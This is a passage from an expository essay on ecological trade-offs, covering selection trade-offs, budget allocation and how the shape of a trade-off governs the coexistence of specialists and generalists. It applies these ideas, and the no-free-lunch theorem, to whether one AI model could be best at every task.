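This leaves open Levins's question of why specialists have not disappeared if generalists are better. The generalists had more genes, and specialists had arisen repeatedly by losing genes and abilities. A yeast that lives on one sugar loses little when a gene for digesting another sugar stops working, so gene loss may keep producing specialists from generalists. Hittinger considers this possible but not established. Different habitats do not seem to explain why specialists persist, since the researchers found both kinds in soil and on flowers.

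Laboratory growth rates may also be a poor guide to competition in the wild, where food is often scarce. The R* rule implies that the type that grows fastest on plentiful food can lose to one that survives on less. *The evolution of competitive ability for essential resources* reports that populations of a single-celled alga with the highest maximum growth rates also needed more light, nitrogen and phosphorus to sustain themselves. If yeasts face a similar trade-off, a slow-growing specialist might outlast a generalist when sugar runs low.

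The same algae show how easily a study can miss a trade-off. Populations that competed better for nitrogen also tended to compete better for phosphorus, but they grew more slowly when resources were plentiful. A researcher who compared only competition for nitrogen and phosphorus would have concluded that some populations were simply better than others.

### Trade-offs that competition leaves behind

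Species can appear to face a trade-off even if nothing prevents an organism from being good at everything. Fox took this argument from the economist Nick Rowe, who compared the possible combinations of two traits to shotgun holes in a target. The holes are scattered in all directions, so a high value of one trait does not imply a low value of the other. But competition removes the types that do badly at both, and the survivors lie along the upper-right edge of the scatter, where a type that is better in one trait is usually worse in the other.

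Suppose that five types of bird have these scores for eating two foods:

| Type | Seeds | Insects | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | Survives |
| B | 7 | 6 | Survives |
| C | 4 | 8 | Survives |
| D | 5 | 5 | Dies out, because B is better at both |
| E | 2 | 2 | Dies out, because A, B and C are better at both |

Across all five types, the two scores are almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.02. (A correlation runs from −1, when one score always falls as the other rises, to 1, when they always rise together.) Among the three survivors, the correlation is −0.97. An ecologist who arrived after D and E died out would see a strong trade-off, although no rule linked the two abilities. This is a selection trade-off, which appears only because competition has eliminated weaker types. Whether B could last between A and C depends on the shape of the trade-off, but A and C alone would show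 the same pattern.

The argument fails if one type is best at eating both foods, since only that type would then survive. If skill at eating seeds is independent of skill at eating insects, the best of five types at eating seeds has a one in five chance of also being the best at eating insects. With n types and k foods, the chance that a single type is best at eating all of them is 1/n^(k−1), which is 1 in 125 for five types and four foods. A superspecies is therefore unlikely to arise by chance when there are many resources, but only if skill at using each resource is independent of skill at using the others.

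Anything that protects weaker types will also hide a selection trade-off. If birds of types D and E keep arriving from another island, they will stay in the population and the two scores will look unrelated. After reading Fox's post, the biologist Rees Kassen told him that trade-offs between environments are weaker and less common than biologists tend to expect. Fox suggested that migration might be one reason.

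The two kinds of trade-off differ in whether a better type could appear later. Suppose a sixth type, F, would score 10 for seeds and 9 for insects. F cannot exist under a constraint trade-off, but if the trade-off is only a result of selection, F could appear at any time and displace all the others.

New technology can remove a trade-off. *fitness trade offs and macrofoundations* (2016), a blog post about Rowe's argument, repeats his example of fuel injection, which gave cars both more power and better fuel economy. It also suggests that early organisms may have faced few trade-offs because evolution had tried few of the possible designs. Large AI models are only a few years old, so a trade-off among the models now on sale may likewise reflect the designs that developers have tried so far. If so, a better design could remove it.

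Constraint and selection can both contribute to the same pattern. *About Darwinian Demons, varying winners and lost losers in phytoplankton* combines 21 years of plankton samples from Lake Constance with published measurements of the species' traits. Faster-growing species tended to have weaker defences against predators, and no species was very good or very bad at both growth and defence. Selection can explain why none were very bad at both, since such a species might be able to live but would probably lose to its competitors. It cannot explain why none were very good at both, because it would have favoured them. Either some constraint prevents such species or they have not evolved yet.

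The plankton trade-off also affected which species did well. As grazing by tiny animals increased from early spring to summer, the better-defended, slower-growing species became more common.

### When larger budgets hide a trade-off

Every individual can also face a trade-off that does not show up when researchers compare individuals. Richer families tend to have both bigger houses and better cars, although any one family could have bought a better car by choosing a smaller house. In 1986, the biologists Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong published a model that explains the same effect in living things by separating acquisition (how much an individual obtains) from allocation (how it divides that amount).

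Let E be an individual's budget, the total it can spend across all its abilities. If it spends a share p on one ability and the rest on another, the two abilities are

pE and (1 − p)E

When two abilities share a fixed budget, any gain in one is an equal loss in the other. In a hypothetical group of four individuals, two have a budget of 10 and two have a budget of 20. Each puts 40 per cent into one ability and 60 per cent into the other.

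| Individual | Budget | Ability 1 | Ability 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| 4 | 20 | 12 | 8 |

The trade-off is clear between individuals 1 and 2, and between 3 and 4. Across all four, however, the two abilities have a correlation of 0.43, so an individual that is better at one tends to be better at the other. Changing only how much the budgets and shares vary can reverse this correlation. If the budgets were 14 and 16, and each individual spent 20 per cent on one ability and 80 per cent on the other, it would be −0.98.

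When budgets and shares vary independently, the correlation is positive if

m(1 − m) × V(E) > V(p) × (M² + V(E))

Here m is the average share, M is the average budget, and V(E) and V(p) are the variances of the budgets and the shares, which measure how widely they vary. Large differences in budget hide the trade-off by making the left side bigger, while large differences in how individuals divide their budgets reveal it by making the right side bigger.

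An experimenter can detect a hidden trade-off by changing how individuals spend their budgets without selecting individuals that have larger budgets. Biologists have done this many times by adding chicks to birds' nests. Winder, Simons and Burke (2025), in *No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival in a meta-analysis*, combined 58 results from such experiments with 20 results from birds that had naturally laid different numbers of eggs. Parents were less likely to survive the year if experimenters had enlarged their broods, but birds that naturally laid more eggs were more likely to survive. The two effects were similar in size and opposite in direction, as the model predicts if some birds have larger budgets than others.

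Winder and colleagues estimated that this hidden trade-off would hardly affect a bird's lifetime number of offspring unless the bird had to raise more chicks than its species ever does naturally. The trade-off is much stronger between species, and those that produce more young each year generally live shorter lives. *A review on trade-offs at the warm and cold ends of geographical distributions* therefore distinguishes trade-offs within an individual, within a population's genes and between evolutionary lineages. A trade-off can be visible at one level and not at another.

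Studies of other animals have found a similar positive relationship. *Lifetime fitness and annual survival are heritable and highly genetically correlated* reports that, in wild baboons, genes associated with better survival are also associated with more offspring. The paper notes that a subtle trade-off could still exist, because an animal has to stay alive to reproduce. *Intraspecific Variation in Parental Care May Reflect Variation in Parental Quality* cites one meta-analysis that found little evidence of trade-offs in measured traits and another that found none in the underlying genes. It suggests this may be because some individuals acquire more resources than others.

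A negative correlation can be just as misleading. Oaks tend to grow less in years when they reproduce more, but according to *The Rate-Size Trade-Off Structures Intraspecific Variation in Daphnia ambigua Life History Parameters*, this was because the climate affected both growth and reproduction. To establish a trade-off, a researcher has to identify the constraint that causes it.

Even a real constraint may not protect weaker competitors. In the table of four individuals, the two with a budget of 20 are better at both abilities than the two with a budget of 10. If these were competing types and maintaining the larger budget had no downside, the types with the smaller budget would not do better on any resource. The same could happen among AI models, because developers use very different amounts of compute for training. Strong scores on many tasks would not show that a model was free of trade-offs,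 since its developer might still have to choose how to divide the training budget. But a model trained on a much smaller budget could still lose at every task, and it would then need some other advantage, such as a lower price.

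## How strong a trade-off must be

Even if every type faces a trade-off, the number of types that can coexist may be one, a few or unlimited. The number depends on how much a type loses by dividing its budget among several resources, and on whether all types have the same budget.

### Equal budgets

Some marine ecosystems contain a hundred or more species of plankton that compete for a handful of nutrients. Posfai, Taillefumier and Wingreen (2017), in *Metabolic Trade-Offs Promote Diversity in a Model Ecosystem*, proposed that a trade-off could explain this. They modelled microbes that use enzymes to take up and process nutrients. Each species divides a budget E among p nutrients in its own way. Let α_j be its ability to take up nutrient j, which is proportional to the enzymes it allocates to that nutrient. If all enzymes cost the same, then

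α_1 + α_2 + … + α_p = E

Every species has the same budget and the same death rate. The nutrients can replace each other, and they arrive at a constant rate in a well-mixed environment.

Suppose that 60 units of nutrient 1 and 40 units of nutrient 2 arrive each day. Every species has an enzyme budget of 1 per cell, and a population holds steady when each cell takes up one unit of food a day. Species A puts 80 per cent of its budget into nutrient 1, and species B puts in 30 per cent. Their populations settle at 60 cells of A and 40 of B. Together they devote 60 per cent of their enzymes to nutrient 1, which makes up 60 per cent of the supply. Each unit of enzyme then brings in one unit of food a day, whichever nutrient it processes.

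A species C that splits its budget evenly also takes up exactly one unit per cell, as would any other species with a budget of 1. A community of 52 cells of A, 28 of B and 20 of C is just as steady as the original one, and any number of other species could join.

This works only if the supply lies between the most extreme strategies present. If nutrient 1 made up 90 per cent of the supply, no combination of these three species could match it, and A would exclude the other two. With three nutrients, each strategy is a point on a triangle, and so is the supply, which must fall inside a rubber band stretched around the strategies. Adding a single species can therefore allow a whole community to coexist. In one of Posfai and colleagues' simulations, all the species but one died out, but every species survived when they added one whose strategy extended the band around the supply.

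In the model, species can outnumber the resources that limit them, which seems to break the rule that competitors cannot do so. But the extra species coexist only in the weak sense of neutral theory, because all species do equally well once the nutrients are in balance.

### The shape of the trade-off

Caetano, Ispolatov and Doebeli (2021), in *Evolution of diversity in metabolic strategies*, changed one assumption of this model. They allowed the cost of an ability to rise faster or more slowly than the ability itself:

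α_1^γ + α_2^γ + … + α_p^γ = E

The trade-off exponent γ (gamma) determines how much a type loses or gains by splitting its budget. The table below shows what a type with a budget of 1 can do with two resources.

| γ | Ability at one resource if it gets the whole budget | Ability at each resource after an even split | Total after an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.463 | 0.926 |
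| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.707 | 1.414 |

All four rows describe a trade-off, but a generalist's total is lower than a specialist's when γ is below 1 and higher when γ is above 1.

Caetano and colleagues started their simulations with one species and three resources, and regularly added mutants that divided the budget slightly differently. Whatever the value of γ, the population first evolved into a generalist that divided its budget in the same proportions as the supply. With γ at 1.1, evolution stopped there, leaving the generalist as the only species. With γ at 0.9, the population split into three species, each living on exactly one resource. Many species with different strategies built up only when γ was exactly 1.

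The population splits at γ = 0.9 because a mutant that shifts some of its budget from any resource to another gains more than it loses. As mutants that favour resource 1 become common, they deplete it, which gives an advantage to those that favour resources 2 and 3. The population therefore divides instead of moving in one direction.

The results did not depend on evolution. When Caetano and colleagues started with 200 species and allowed no mutations, typically one specialist per resource survived if γ was below 1, and one or a few similar generalists if γ was above 1. When they gave each resource its own exponent, species specialised only on the resources with an exponent below 1, so fewer species evolved than there were resources.

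In the 1960s, Richard Levins linked specialisation to the shape of a trade-off, using what he called a fitness set. This set contains a point for each possible type, plotted on a graph with its fitness in one environment on the horizontal axis and its fitness in another on the vertical axis. Part of the set's edge represents the trade-off. Donaldson Matasci (2008) explains in *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty* that the set is convex, with an edge that bulges outwards, if the trade-off is weak, and concave if it is strong. A weak trade-off corresponds to γ above 1 and a strong one to γ below 1.

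As Rueffler, Van Dooren and Metz (2005) explain in *The Evolution of Resource Specialization through Frequency-Dependent and Frequency-Independent Mechanisms*, Levins's method predicts a generalist if the set is convex and one of the two specialists if it is concave. It does not predict that both specialists will survive, because it leaves out frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's success depends on how common each type is. Competition for food creates this kind of selection, so both specialists can survive.

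### Substitutes, varied landscapes and searching

A strong trade-off is not always enough for two types to coexist. In *Evolution of resource specialisation in competitive metacommunities*, Wickman, Diehl and Brännström (2019) varied both the shape of the trade-off and how well one resource could replace the other. They found that in a uniform environment, two types could coexist over evolutionary time only if the trade-off favoured specialists strongly enough and the resources were close enough substitutes.

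To see why substitutes matter, suppose that plants need both nitrogen and phosphorus, and that one type is better at taking up nitrogen and the other at taking up phosphorus. Phosphorus then limits the first type's growth, but that type still consumes mostly nitrogen, which its competitor needs more. Each type holds back the other more than itself, so they cannot coexist stably. The two plants in the earlier nitrogen and phosphorus example avoided this because each took up more of the nutrient that limited its own growth. Wickman and colleagues assumed instead that each type takes up more of the nutrient it is better at capturing, and they acknowledge that this may not hold for all plants.

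Their simulations of varied landscapes show that a stronger trade-off can also reduce diversity. When the supply of two substitutable resources varied from place to place, a nearly proportional trade-off let many types adapt to local conditions. A trade-off that strongly favoured specialists left only two types, because the complete specialists depleted both resources everywhere and no intermediate type could survive. Tilman's prediction of unlimited coexistence on two resources therefore depends on the shape of the trade-off as well as a varied supply.

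Specialists also have to find the resource they are good at using. *Evolution Restricts the Coexistence of Specialists and Generalists* (Egas, Dieckmann and Sabelis, 2004) modelled animals that choose between two habitats and sometimes choose badly. When the trade-off affected both a population's growth rate and its maximum size, specialists often could not invade a population of generalists unless they chose their habitats accurately. A generalist loses less by choosing the wrong habitat. Specialised AI models could have a similar disadvantage if users do not know which one suits a task.

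Egas and colleagues also found that when two specialists and a generalist could coexist, the arrangement was stable against further evolution. But gradual evolution usually could not produce it, so the missing type had to arrive from elsewhere or appear through a large mutation. This matters less for AI models, because a developer can design a very different model without going through a series of small changes.

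### How close to proportional is close enough

Exact proportionality is unlikely in living cells, but how far real trade-offs depart from it is less clear. In eLife's published reviews of the 2021 paper, one reviewer argued that enzymes are usually so scarce compared with the substances they process that the departure is only about 0.1 to 1 per cent. If so, the model with γ = 1 might still be a useful approximation.

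Caetano and colleagues replied that the difference in concentration is often much smaller than the reviewer supposed. Of 103 substances measured in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, 46 were below 100 micromoles per litre, while some important enzymes reach tens or even hundreds of micromoles per litre. Experiments that change the amount of an enzyme also rarely find a proportional change in the rate of the process it supports. In any case, when Caetano and colleagues ran their simulation with γ at 0.99, no more species survived than there were resources.

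Their evidence that the relationship is not proportional does not show whether γ is usually above or below 1. Adding more of an enzyme generally brings diminishing returns, which corresponds to γ above 1 and favours a generalist. But some enzymes work only when several identical parts join, so doubling the number of parts can more than double the number of working enzymes. This corresponds to γ below 1 and favours specialists.

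A small departure from proportionality also takes a long time to have its full effect. With two resources and γ at 0.99, an even split gives a generalist a total ability of 0.993, compared with 1 for a specialist. Once specialists are established, the ratio of generalists to specialists takes about 100 average lifetimes to halve. The reviewers also commented that new types arriving at a low rate could make up for such slow losses. A nearly proportional trade-off can therefore keep many types around for a long time, even though it does not give each of them a niche.

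The reviewers also pointed out that a non-proportional trade-off has much the same effect as giving species unequal budgets. When γ is below 1, for example, specialists do as well as they would under a proportional trade-off if they had larger budgets than generalists.

### Unequal budgets

In the example with species A and B, each unit of enzyme brought in one unit of food a day. A newcomer with a budget of 1.01 would take up 1.01 units however it divided its budget, so its population would grow at the others' expense. In Posfai and colleagues' model, differences in budgets or death rates therefore reduce diversity unless chance plays a part.

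In *Spatial ecology of territorial populations*, Weiner, Posfai and Wingreen (2019) simulated 2,000 sets of 20 species competing for two nutrients, with budgets that varied randomly around an average of 1. In a well-mixed environment, any difference in budgets left only one or two surviving species. Two can survive because a species that uses only nutrient 1 leaves all of nutrient 2 for its competitor, even if the specialist has ten times the budget.

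The result was different when each species occupied its own stretch of a ring and nutrients spread gradually from one stretch to the next. Weiner and colleagues compared the two environments using the same ten strategies:

| | Equal budgets | Unequal budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed environment | 10 species survive | 2 species survive |
| Separate territories | 3 species survive | 7 species survive |

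When species have separate territories and equal budgets, those that can live on the lowest total concentration of nutrients tend to take over. They lose their lead if their budgets are even slightly smaller than the others', but other species need much larger budgets to take over. Random differences in budgets therefore tend to weaken the leading species more than they create new leaders. A marketplace where every customer can easily switch to any AI model is closer to the well-mixed environment than to separate territories.

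Chance can also reduce the effect of unequal budgets. Posfai and colleagues simulated a version of their model with random births and deaths and a steady arrival of new species. Diversity hardly changed as long as the differences in budgets and death rates stayed below a threshold. But they estimated that this threshold shrinks as the population grows, so even tiny differences matter in large populations. The threshold is roughly proportional to log(S)/S, where S is the number of individuals, which makes it about 3,300 times smaller for a population of a million than for a population of 100.

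The advantage of a larger budget also depends on how much food is available. Erez, Lopez and colleagues modelled microbes that receive their food in batches in *Nutrient levels and trade-offs control diversity in a serial dilution ecosystem* (2020). The microbes grow until the food runs out, and a small sample starts the next batch. In one set of simulations, each batch began with 958 cells from the previous batch and 50 from a fixed pool of 21 species. The species' budgets had a standard deviation of 10 per cent.

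When each batch contained little food, the newcomers from the pool kept diversity high despite the unequal budgets. Diversity fell as the amount of food increased, but there were still more species than resources. With equal amounts of two nutrients, the species with the largest budget eventually became the most common. When one nutrient made up 95 per cent of the food, its specialist was the most common species when food was scarce, but the species with the largest budget again became more common as food increased.

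This happens because growth compounds. Suppose one species has 10 per cent more of every enzyme than another that divides its budget in the same way. Each time the weaker species doubles, the ratio of the stronger population to the weaker one rises by about 7 per cent. If there is enough food for the weaker species to double ten times, that ratio doubles. A large supply of food therefore does not necessarily protect weaker competitors.

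Real microbes can make only a limited amount of protein, but Erez and colleagues note that nobody knows how strictly this limits their abilities, and suggest measuring it. In *Effect of resource dynamics on species packing in diverse ecosystems*, Cui, Marsland and Mehta (2019) calculated that when species keep to a common budget only approximately, fewer species survive than there are resources, although trade-offs can still increase the number of survivors.

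### How large a budget lets a generalist win

A trade-off that favours specialists gives them some protection against a generalist with a larger budget. The calculation below illustrates how much. It is derived from the model of Caetano and colleagues, in which all species have the same budget.

Suppose that p resources arrive in equal amounts and that γ is below 1. A generalist with a budget of E spends E/p on each resource. This gives it an ability of (E/p)^(1/γ) at each one, so its total is

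p(E/p)^(1/γ)

The generalist's population grows until the resources are so scarce that this total only just sustains it. Now a specialist with a budget of 1 arrives. It has an ability of 1 at its own resource and 0 at the rest. Since all the resources are equally scarce, the specialist can increase only if the generalist's total is less than 1. It cannot invade once

p(E/p)^(1/γ) ≥ 1, which is the same as E ≥ p^(1−γ)

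A partly specialised type would do no better, because when γ is below 1, a budget of 1 gives the highest total if all of it goes into one resource. A generalist whose budget is above the threshold can also invade a community that already has a specialist for every resource. The table shows the threshold for different values of p and γ.

| Number of resources (p) | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.7 | γ = 0.5 | Generalist's ability at each resource, compared with its specialist |
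|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.07 | 1.23 | 1.41 | 50 per cent |
| 10 | 1.26 | 2.00 | 3.16 | 10 per cent |
| 100 | 1.58 | 3.98 | 10 | 1 per cent |

With two resources and γ at 0.9, a generalist needs a budget only 7 per cent larger than a specialist's to exclude both specialists. With 100 resources and γ at 0.5, it needs ten times a specialist's budget to exclude all 100 specialists, even though each specialist is 100 times better than the generalist at its own resource.

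This generalist is not a superspecies, because each resource has a specialist that does better on it. If the generalist had to live on a single resource, it would need far more of it than the specialist does, so the R* rule would favour the specialist. The generalist wins because it combines small amounts of food from every resource, which lets it survive when each one is too scarce to support a specialist. A type can therefore exclude its competitors without being best at anything.

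If the supply is uneven, the threshold changes and depends on how the generalist splits its budget. With two resources, one making up 90 per cent of the supply, and γ at 0.9, a generalist that still splits its budget evenly needs a budget of 1.82 to exclude both specialists, because it invests too little in the common resource. If its abilities are 0.9 at the common resource and 0.1 at the rare one, a budget of 1.04 is enough.

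The generalist's advantage also disappears if specialists have equally large budgets. With γ at 0.5, a specialist with a budget of 10 has an ability of 100 at its own resource, while a generalist that spreads the same budget evenly over 100 resources has a total ability of only 1. A generalist can win only if its competitors cannot or do not use as large a budget.

Finally, the calculation assumes that every type needs the same amount of food to replace its losses, whatever its budget. If the need for food instead rose in proportion to the budget, the generalist would need a budget of p to keep specialists out, which is 2 instead of 1.07 in the first example and 100 instead of 10 in the second. With a budget of p, a generalist is as good at each resource as the specialist on it, so in this case it could not exclude the specialists until it had matched all of them. For an AI model, the comparable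 question is how much a larger training budget also raises the cost of each answer.

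## Whether the no-free-lunch theorem rules out a model that is best at everything

Biologists have to measure living things to find trade-offs, but some AI researchers believe mathematics guarantees that AI models face them. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem, a result about learning from data, as proof that no model can be best at everything.

The idea that general AI must face trade-offs is older than today's large models. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his website The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly stated it as an engineering maxim: "You cannot optimize every dimension. You can only have tradeoffs." He compared a general mind to a Swiss army knife, which does many things only passably. Kelly thought of intelligence as many separate abilities. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person can do. He also noted that 200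 years after the industrial revolution, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task.

Kelly did not estimate how large the trade-offs were. One reply, *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, argues that the trade-offs constraining human cognition do not limit artificial minds. Another, *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, from Princeton's research centre CITP, predicts that machine intelligence will almost certainly surpass human intelligence. That could happen even if Kelly was right about trade-offs between machines, because a general model might beat people at every task and still lose to a specialised model at one of them.

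### Why every learner has the same average

A learner is any rule that uses examples with known answers to make predictions about new cases. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compared learners only on new cases and showed that, for any two learners, in effect as many possible problems favour one as favour the other.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose a learner has data on six kinds, all of which tasted bad, and has to predict whether each of the other two is tasty. There are four possibilities, and the table shows how many of the two predictions each of three learners would get right in each case.

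| Truth about the two new kinds | A predicts that both are bad | B predicts that both are tasty | C predicts that only the first is tasty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the first is tasty | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Only the second is tasty | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both are tasty | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Learner A continues the pattern in the data and learner B does the opposite, but each averages one correct prediction out of two, the same as tossing a coin.

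Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove the general result by counting. If there are n possible inputs and k possible answers, and the learner has seen the answers for m inputs, then k^(n−m) complete sets of answers fit the data. For any unseen input, each possible answer appears in exactly 1/k of those sets. In one of their examples, an unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range, and the learner has seen that it leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged. About 288 billion billion rules fit these three examples, and as many of them turn 0 into 9 as into 0, the answer most people would guess.

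To do better than chance, a learner therefore needs an assumption that does not come from the data, such as a preference for simple rules. Researchers call this an inductive bias. Experience with earlier problems cannot replace it, because predicting the next problem from earlier ones also requires an assumption.

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar theorem for search, in which a program tries one option after another to find the best. Every search method, including choosing at random, does equally well when averaged over all possible problems. A method that always moves towards worse options does as well as one that always moves towards better ones. Wolpert and Macready counted only how many different options a method tried, not how long it ran.

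### The argument for specialised AI

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, apply the theorem to the aims of AI research. One of the co-authors is Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, a leading prize in computer science. They want the field to stop aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which often means an AI that can do everything a person can. They would rather judge an AI by how quickly it learns new tasks that matter. Their case for specialisation has six parts:

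- **Human limits:** People are not general either. Even Magnus Carlsen, often considered the greatest chess player ever, plays poorly by the standards of computers.
- **No free lunch:** No single algorithm works best on every problem.
- **Finite resources:** A system that spreads a limited supply of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at those.
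- **Ecology and markets:** Organisms face trade-offs between niches, so selection tends to favour specialists. Markets likewise eliminate products that are too expensive or not good enough.
- **Negative transfer:** Training one model on several tasks can make it worse at some of them.
- **Track record:** AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, made dramatic gains because its developers designed and trained it for that one task.

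Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that protein folding and laundry folding should be handled by different AI systems. They expect a system that does both to perform worse than a specialist at each task, unless it contains specialised parts.

### Possible problems and real tasks

The theorem covers every possible problem, but coexistence depends only on tasks that somebody needs done. Suppose only the first two rows of the table in the oatmeal example ever occur. Learner A does better than B in one row and equally well in the other. B has no niche, because it does better than A only in a case that never arises. Learners A and C still face a trade-off, because each is better in one of the two rows. The theorem cannot show whether two real AI models are more like A and B or A and C.

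The no-free-lunch theorem cannot show that a specialist will outperform a general model at any particular task, because it applies to specialists too. Averaged over all possible problems, a learner designed for proteins does no better than a general one, or than guessing.

The theorem also does not show that one model cannot be good at both proteins and laundry. Learner A cannot be right in every row because the same question has different answers in different rows. Questions about proteins are different from questions about laundry, so a single model could answer both correctly. It might lack the capacity or training to do so, but the theorem does not address such resource limits.

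The blog post *Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019) similarly argues that researchers often cite the theorem as evidence that no single model can be the best at everything, when it actually shows that learning requires assumptions.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that treating all possible problems as equally likely amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because past cases then carry no information about new ones. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, had already explained that the theorems do not require believing that all problems are equally likely. In his view, they show that a method's performance depends on how well it fits the problems it is used on. He adds that knowing real problems are not equally likely does not reveal which method is best for them. Anyone who expects a general model to be best therefore needs evidence that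 real tasks have enough in common.

### What real data have in common

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues offer such evidence in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023). The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces them. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a very short program, while a million random digits almost certainly do not. At most about one in 500,000 binary strings of a given length has a program at least 20 digits shorter than the string itself. An average over all possible datasets is therefore almost entirely an average over data with no pattern to learn. Real datasets are different, and Goldblum and colleagues could compress most of those they tested by a large amount.

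Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether a learner designed for one domain could find patterns in another. They turned each row of data tables on subjects such as airline delays into a small image, with one pixel per column. They then trained a type of neural network designed for photographs to make predictions from these images. It did well, even though the positions of the pixels meant nothing. The researchers attribute this to a general preference for simple patterns, which they also found in GPT-3, an early large language model, and even in untrained language models with random weights.

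A single learner can also combine the strengths of two others. Goldblum and colleagues used one image network that did well on small datasets and another that did well on large ones. They averaged the networks' outputs, with a penalty for relying on the larger network, and the combination did well on both kinds of dataset.

*Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) considers how widely data are spread over the possible inputs. If most of the data fall on a small share of those inputs, the original theorem no longer holds, but a version adapted to such data does. How much training data is enough then depends roughly on the number of common inputs, which can be far smaller than the number of possible inputs.

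These results make it plausible that one learning method can do well in many domains. They do not show that it would be the best in each, since a network designed for photographs can do well on tables and still perform worse than a method designed for tables. The same learning method can also produce different trained models. Two companies could use it, one on proteins and the other on laundry, and end up with two specialised models. So many different models could remain in use even if every developer adopted the same method.

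### A generalist made of specialists

In theory, a generalist with unlimited computing power would have almost no disadvantage. Ebtekar and colleagues start with a generalist that combines the predictions of many specialists. Suppose there are 1,000 specialists, and each gives a probability for every possible outcome. The generalist takes a weighted average of their probabilities. The weights start equal, and after each outcome, the specialists that gave it a higher probability gain weight.

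The usual penalty for a prediction is the logarithm of 1 divided by the probability that the predictor gave to the actual outcome. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit and a probability of 1/4 costs 2 bits. The generalist's total penalty exceeds the best specialist's by at most

log₂(1/w)

where w is the weight that specialist started with. For 1,000 specialists with equal weights, this is about 10 bits in total, however long the sequence. Over a million predictions, it is 0.00001 bits for each.

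Solomonoff induction extends this idea from 1,000 specialists to all possible computer programs, with more weight on shorter ones. Ebtekar and colleagues consider a version that can also draw on stored background information. They prove that another predictor can do substantially better only if its code contains information about the data that the general one lacks. For example, a hospital's model might beat an ideal general model because its developers trained it on private patient records. Private data could therefore give a specialised model a niche even without a trade-off in ability.

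No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. Even the simpler generalist has to run 1,000 specialists for every prediction, so it would be far more expensive to run than any one of them. Ebtekar and colleagues leave running time out of their analysis and acknowledge a trade-off between using less time and learning from less data. So although an ideal generalist loses little accuracy, specialists could still outcompete it by being cheaper to run.

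### General and universal intelligence

LeCun had already disagreed publicly about generality with Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that human intelligence only seems general and is really highly specialised. Hassabis replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues define universal intelligence as the ability to act intelligently in every environment a computer could simulate.

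Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree around the mix of problems it is learning to solve. But he considered a system general if its design would let it learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described both human brains and large AI models as approximations of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that has unlimited memory and can run any program. In reply to LeCun's example of how badly people play chess, he said it was amazing that people had been able to invent the game at all.

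Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people are neither general nor universal in these senses. They argue that even if a brain is roughly equivalent to a Turing machine, its limited memory, time and attention let it handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Kelly made a similar point in 2017, writing that all computers are equivalent only if they have unlimited time and memory.

Both sides therefore agree that a finite system must specialise to some extent. Whether models can coexist depends on how much the target distribution includes. If it includes everything people will pay for, a model can fail at nearly all possible problems without leaving a niche for a competitor. But Hassabis's kind of generality gives a model no particular advantage over its rivals, because a model that could learn anything with enough time might still be slower or worse at a task than one already specialised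 in it.

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that calling a system general has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how often each occurs, how to measure success and what resources the system may use. He also shows that a small change in the mix of tasks can make a system stop meeting such a definition. The same applies to "best at everything". A model can have the highest average score over all the tasks in use and still be worse than a rival at one of them, and that task may be enough to support the rival.

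### Finite resources

The finite-resources argument is the stronger part of the case and does not depend on the theorem. Every developer has to divide limited compute, data and staff among a model's abilities. But the example of infinitely many tasks exaggerates the problem, because people pay for a limited number of tasks that have a lot in common.

Suppose that ten specialised models each need 100 units of training compute, and that a share s of this work, such as learning to read, is the same for all ten. A general model has to do the common part only once. To match all ten specialists, it needs a budget of

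100 × (s + 10(1 − s))

| Share of the work common to all ten tasks | Budget the general model needs |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| 50 per cent | 550 |
| 90 per cent | 190 |
| 99 per cent | 109 |

With a budget of only 100, the general model falls short of the specialists in every row, as Goldfeder and colleagues would expect. But a developer that sells to all ten groups of customers may be able to afford more. With ten times a specialist's budget, the general model could match every specialist even if the tasks had nothing in common, and beat them if the tasks overlapped at all. The calculation leaves out negative transfer, which would raise the budget the general model needs, and the cost of running a larger model. How much tasks overlap and how budgets compare are empirical questions.

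Goldfeder and colleagues add that planning is extremely hard to compute in the worst case, and that a specialised agent can avoid the hardest cases by restricting what it handles. This helps a specialist only if customers' tasks are close to the worst case, or if a general model cannot recognise an easy case and treat it as one.

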